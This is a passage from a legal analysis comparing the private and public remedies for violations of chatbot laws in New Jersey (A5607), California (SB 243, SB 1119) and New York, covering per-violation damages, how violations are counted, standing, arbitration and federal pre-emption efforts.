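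Giella mentions only actual damages, fees and costs for users, while the official statement also includes a fixed sum. The statement is the better guide because it accompanies the bill and its sum matches the model's. Without the fixed sum, the woman in Camden might have to prove a financial loss to recover anything.

The statement does not specify which provisions users can sue under. The model bill that Fairplay co-wrote lets users sue under its rules on data, security, notices and claims of professional authority. Under that bill, only public authorities can act on a missed risk assessment. If A5607 follows this division, a user could sue over the sale of a chat log, training without consent or a chatbot that posed as a doctor. The division is sensible because a missed assessment rarely harms an identifiable person.

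The civil penalty is fixed at $5,000, so a judge may have no power to reduce it for a shop that kept some parcel enquiries a day too long, though the state could choose not to pursue the shop. The penalty applies to any violation of "the bill's provisions", which, read literally, include the duty to prevent injuries. A provider that injured a user might therefore owe $5,000 to the state as well as compensation to the user.

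### Changes from the model's remedies

A5607 appears to have dropped several remedies from the model bill. The model bill caps a user's damages at $5,000 for all violations of its rules on notices and professional claims combined, unless actual damages are higher. It has no such cap for data violations. The official statement on A5607 lists damages of $5,000 per violation and mentions no cap. If a companion chatbot falsely called itself a psychologist in 50 conversations, the user would receive $5,000 under the model bill but might receive $250,000 under A5607.

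Other changes favour providers. The model allows punitive damages (awarded on top of compensation, to punish the defendant) for "reckless and knowing violations". It also lets users seek injunctions, and lets district attorneys and municipalities sue. The official statement mentions none of these, but it lists quite specifically what a successful user receives, so the sponsors probably removed punitive damages and users' injunctions.

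An injured user might still get punitive damages under New Jersey's general law, which allows them for malicious or wanton conduct. That law caps them at $350,000 or five times the compensation, whichever is greater. A user who won $200,000 in compensation could therefore receive up to $1 million more.

Under the model, any violation of its data or transparency rules is also an "injury in fact" to the user. The statement on A5607 doesn't include this provision and refers instead to a user "who has been harmed". This may be the most important change, because it could determine how many users can claim the fixed sum.

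### California's remedies

Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes SB 243 as the first AI chatbot law to expressly provide a private right of action. Regulators enforced the earlier state laws through civil penalties. Under SB 243, a person who suffers an injury in fact from a violation can recover the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus attorney fees and costs. That person can also seek an injunction, which A5607 apparently allows only the attorney general to do.

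California's SB 243 lets a "person" sue, not only a user. The parents of a child who died after an operator failed to maintain a crisis protocol could therefore argue that they suffered an injury themselves. A5607's statement refers to a harmed "user", so parents in New Jersey might have to sue on behalf of the child's estate.

AGG's *Nationwide Wave Ahead?* notes that private suits can cover violations of SB 243's disclosure, safety and reporting requirements. The reporting requirement will be the hardest to sue over, because few people could show that an operator's failure to submit its annual report to the Office of Suicide Prevention injured them.

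SB 243 sets no civil penalty. California's attorney general can probably seek penalties under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats illegal business conduct as unfair competition and allows up to $2,500 per violation.

SB 1119, the children's law, started with much higher penalties. Under the 25 June version, as described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), public prosecutors could seek up to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 per child for an intentional one, plus punitive damages and injunctions. A minor who suffered actual harm, or a parent on the minor's behalf, could sue for actual and punitive damages but not for a fixed sum.

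Legislators revised that version before Newsom signed the act in September, for example by replacing annual audits with audits every two years. The penalty amounts may also have changed, so the signed text is the source to use for the final figures. If the June amounts are unchanged, an intentional violation in California could cost an operator three times as much per child as A5607's civil penalty.

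### New York's remedies

Under the New York companion law, the attorney general can seek an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $15,000 a day. Penalties go to a state suicide prevention fund. Users cannot sue under the law, so a family whose child never received a crisis referral would have to sue for negligence or product liability instead.

A daily penalty doesn't grow with the number of users. An operator that ran a companion without a crisis protocol for 30 days could owe up to $450,000, whether it had 1,000 users or a million. That could bankrupt a small companion app but would be negligible for a company the size of Google. The injunction is the greater threat to a large operator, because a court could order the companion withdrawn until the operator complied.

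Under S9051B, the attorney general can seek a penalty for each violation. According to AGG, the proposal also let harmed users sue and required courts to presume that the chatbot had caused or contributed to their injury unless the operator proved otherwise. This presumption would help families because causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove after a suicide. Legislators amended the bill before it passed, so the signed act may not include the right to sue or the presumption.

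The table compares the measures, using the June version of SB 1119 and the official statement for A5607. The model serves as a guide to which provisions of A5607 users can enforce.

| Measure | Who may sue | Over what | Money | Court orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5607: public enforcement | The state | Any violation | $5,000 per violation | Injunction |
| A5607: user's suit | A harmed user | Probably the data rules and false professional claims | Actual damages or $5,000 per violation, plus fees and costs | None listed |
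| A5607: injury claim | An injured user | An injury from using the chatbot | Compensation for the injury | None listed |
| SB 243 | A person with an injury in fact | Any violation that caused the injury | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, plus fees and costs | Injunction |
| SB 1119: public enforcement | Public prosecutors | Any violation | Up to $5,000 or $15,000 per violation, per child; punitive damages | Injunction or declaration |
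| SB 1119: private suit | A harmed minor, or a parent on the minor's behalf | A violation that caused actual harm | Actual and punitive damages, plus fees | Injunction or declaration |
| New York companion law | Attorney general | Missing crisis protocol or notices | Up to $15,000 a day | Injunction |
| S9051B | Attorney general; the proposal also included harmed users | Banned features for minors | A penalty for each violation | Injunction |

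### The cost of 1,000 violations

If a company committed one violation against each of 1,000 users, and every user sued and won the fixed sum, the company would owe $5 million under A5607 (1,000 × $5,000) and $1 million under SB 243 (1,000 × $1,000).

State civil penalties could add another $5 million under A5607, for a total of $10 million before attorney fees. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, they could add up to $2.5 million, for a total of $3.5 million.

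The same conduct will seldom violate both A5607 and SB 243, so these totals don't necessarily make A5607 the harsher of the two, even though they are several times higher under it. If the company sold 1,000 chat logs, it could owe users $5 million under A5607 and nothing under SB 243, which does not regulate such sales. If it had no crisis protocol, it would violate SB 243 but probably not A5607.

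A companion called "Dr. Rivera, psychologist" that seems human and never discloses that it is AI would break SB 243's disclosure rule and, if A5607 follows the model, New Jersey's rule on professional claims. Comparing $5 million with $1 million is fair in a case like this, where the two could overlap.

### What counts as one violation

The official statement does not explain how to count violations. Suppose a provider used the chat logs of 1,000 users to choose 20 advertisements for each of them. A court could count in several ways:

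- One decision to use chat logs for advertising: one violation, or $5,000.
- One violation for each user: 1,000 violations, or $5 million.
- One violation for each advertisement: 20,000 violations, or $100 million.

Another method would be to count each day as one violation, much as New York's companion law sets its penalty by the day. At $5,000 a day, 30 days of illegal advertising would bring a $150,000 penalty, regardless of the number of users. The official statement does not mention such a rule.

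Damages can depend heavily on how violations are counted. Illinois's biometric privacy law lets people recover $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court held that the restaurant chain White Castle could violate the law every time it scanned a worker's fingerprint without proper consent. The company estimated that damages for about 9,500 workers could exceed $17 billion. In 2024 the legislature amended the law so that each worker could recover only once for repeated scans by the same method.

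Before it passes A5607, New Jersey should add a similar rule that limits each user to one recovery per provision. Someone could still claim $10,000 from a provider that both sold their chat log and trained on it without consent, but the amount a provider owes would not depend on how many advertisements it showed.

### Who counts as harmed

Even if a court counts 1,000 violations, some of the users may be unable to sue. Under A5607 a user must have "been harmed", and under SB 243 a person must have suffered an "injury in fact". Neither phrase clearly covers someone whose data a company mishandled with no noticeable effect.

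New Jersey's Supreme Court decided a similar question in 2018, under a consumer law that let an "aggrieved" consumer recover at least $100. Furniture buyers had sued because their contracts contained unlawful wording. The court held that buyers whom the wording had not harmed could not recover, although the harm didn't have to be financial. A judge who followed that reasoning would probably reject a claim that showed a violation of A5607 but no harm.

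The US Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 2021, in a case about credit files that wrongly flagged people as possible terrorists. Of the 8,185 class members, only the 1,853 whose files the credit bureau TransUnion had sent to other businesses could recover damages in federal court. The rest could not, because the false alerts had stayed in the company's own records.

Chatbot cases could divide in the same way. Selling a chat log resembles sending out a credit file, so all 1,000 users in the example would have a good argument that they were harmed. Keeping a log a month too long is more like leaving the file in a drawer. If hackers then stole 50 of the overdue logs, perhaps only those 50 users could sue, and the fixed damages would fall from $5 million to $250,000.

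The model's injury-in-fact clause would help users in state court, because it would establish that a breach alone is enough to sue. It would help less in federal court, where legislators cannot create an injury by declaring one. Companies can often move class actions worth more than $5 million to federal court, so large cases may end up there whatever the bill provides. If the federal court found no real injury, it would normally send the case back to New Jersey's courts.

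### The dispute over litigation exposure

Critics worry that fixed damages will far exceed the harm that companies' violations do to users. A lawyer named Christie warned in ABA Journal that A5607's statutory damages would create outsized litigation exposure, according to Gadget Review's *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. Before California's SB 243 became law, Crowell & Moring similarly warned in *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* that the bill's private suits posed a potentially significant litigation risk, even for education platforms whose "study buddy" chatbots encourage students to persevere.

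The potential damages support Christie's view. Rutgers's figures suggest that several million New Jersey residents have used ChatGPT, and at $5,000 per violation, a single violation against each of one million users would come to $5 billion. A small tutoring business that forgot to delete 1,000 old chat logs could also face claims for $5 million, even if the chats were about math and nobody outside the company had read them.

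Supporters can reply that without a fixed sum, many violations would go unpunished. Someone whose conversations about debt end up with a data broker has been wronged but may be unable to prove a loss of even $50, and no lawyer would take the case for a share of that. A lawyer might take it if $5,000 and attorney fees were available. A user with a single violation might also manage without a lawyer, because New Jersey's small claims court hears cases worth up to $5,000. EPIC argues more broadly that the bill would let New Jersey residents hold companies accountable in court.

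Actual payments are also likely to be much smaller than the theoretical totals. White Castle settled its fingerprint case for about $9.4 million, well under a thousandth of what it had estimated it could owe. Courts can reduce an award that is far out of proportion to the wrong. Many companies' terms of use also require customers to bring claims individually before a private arbitrator. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have included such a clause for American users who do not opt out. States generally cannot override these clauses because federal law protects arbitration agreements, though children may be able to avoid them by disowning the contract.

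Arbitration weakens both the critics' argument and the bill. A company that uses it to prevent class actions may face only a few dozen claims after wronging a million users. The attorney general is not bound by users' contracts and could still seek penalties for all million users, so enforcement against the largest providers may depend on that office's budget and priorities.

The fixed sum is worth keeping for sales of chat logs and other serious breaches. The legislature could give providers a short period to correct late deletion and similar lapses before users can sue. It could also restore the model's cap on claims over notices and professional authority. These changes would deal with the tutoring business's problem without protecting a company that sold its users' chat logs.

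### Enforcement under the existing laws

Governor Hochul wrote to AI companion companies in November 2025 that New York's companion law was in effect, but the best-known cases against chatbot companies, including the suits against OpenAI by Adam Raine's parents and by eight states, rely on other legal grounds.

Those cases may produce large awards, but they won't show how a judge would count violations of SB 243 or what New York would consider a reasonable crisis protocol. An attorney general can act against a chatbot company without a chatbot statute, as those cases show. A5607 would make such cases easier in New Jersey because it would fix the penalty and prohibit specific conduct, such as selling chat logs, so the state would not have to prove the company had deceived anyone.

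### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The federal government could obstruct enforcement of all these measures. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband funding from states that had them.

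The president's order does not cancel any state law, because a president cannot repeal a state statute. Operators must comply with the California and New York laws unless Congress overrides them, a valid federal regulation conflicts with them or a court blocks them.

The order also called for a proposal to Congress that would override state AI laws but exempt those on child safety. SB 1119 and S9051B fit that exception well. A5607 protects users of every age and is mainly about liability and data, so it would be more exposed to being overridden, as would the parts of SB 243 and New York's companion law that protect adults. The exception applies only to the proposal, so it does not prevent the task force from suing over a children's law.

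The task force could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sales even though most of the affected farms were in other states. A First Amendment challenge to S9051B's ban on personal opinions would have a better chance.

Only the attorney general can enforce New York's companion law, so if a federal court barred the attorney general from doing so, nobody could. A similar order against California's attorney general would not normally stop private suits under SB 243, because the people bringing them would not be parties to the federal case. Operators could still argue that the law was invalid, but they would have to win that argument in each suit. A5607 would also let users sue, so private suits in New Jersey could normally continue after such an order.
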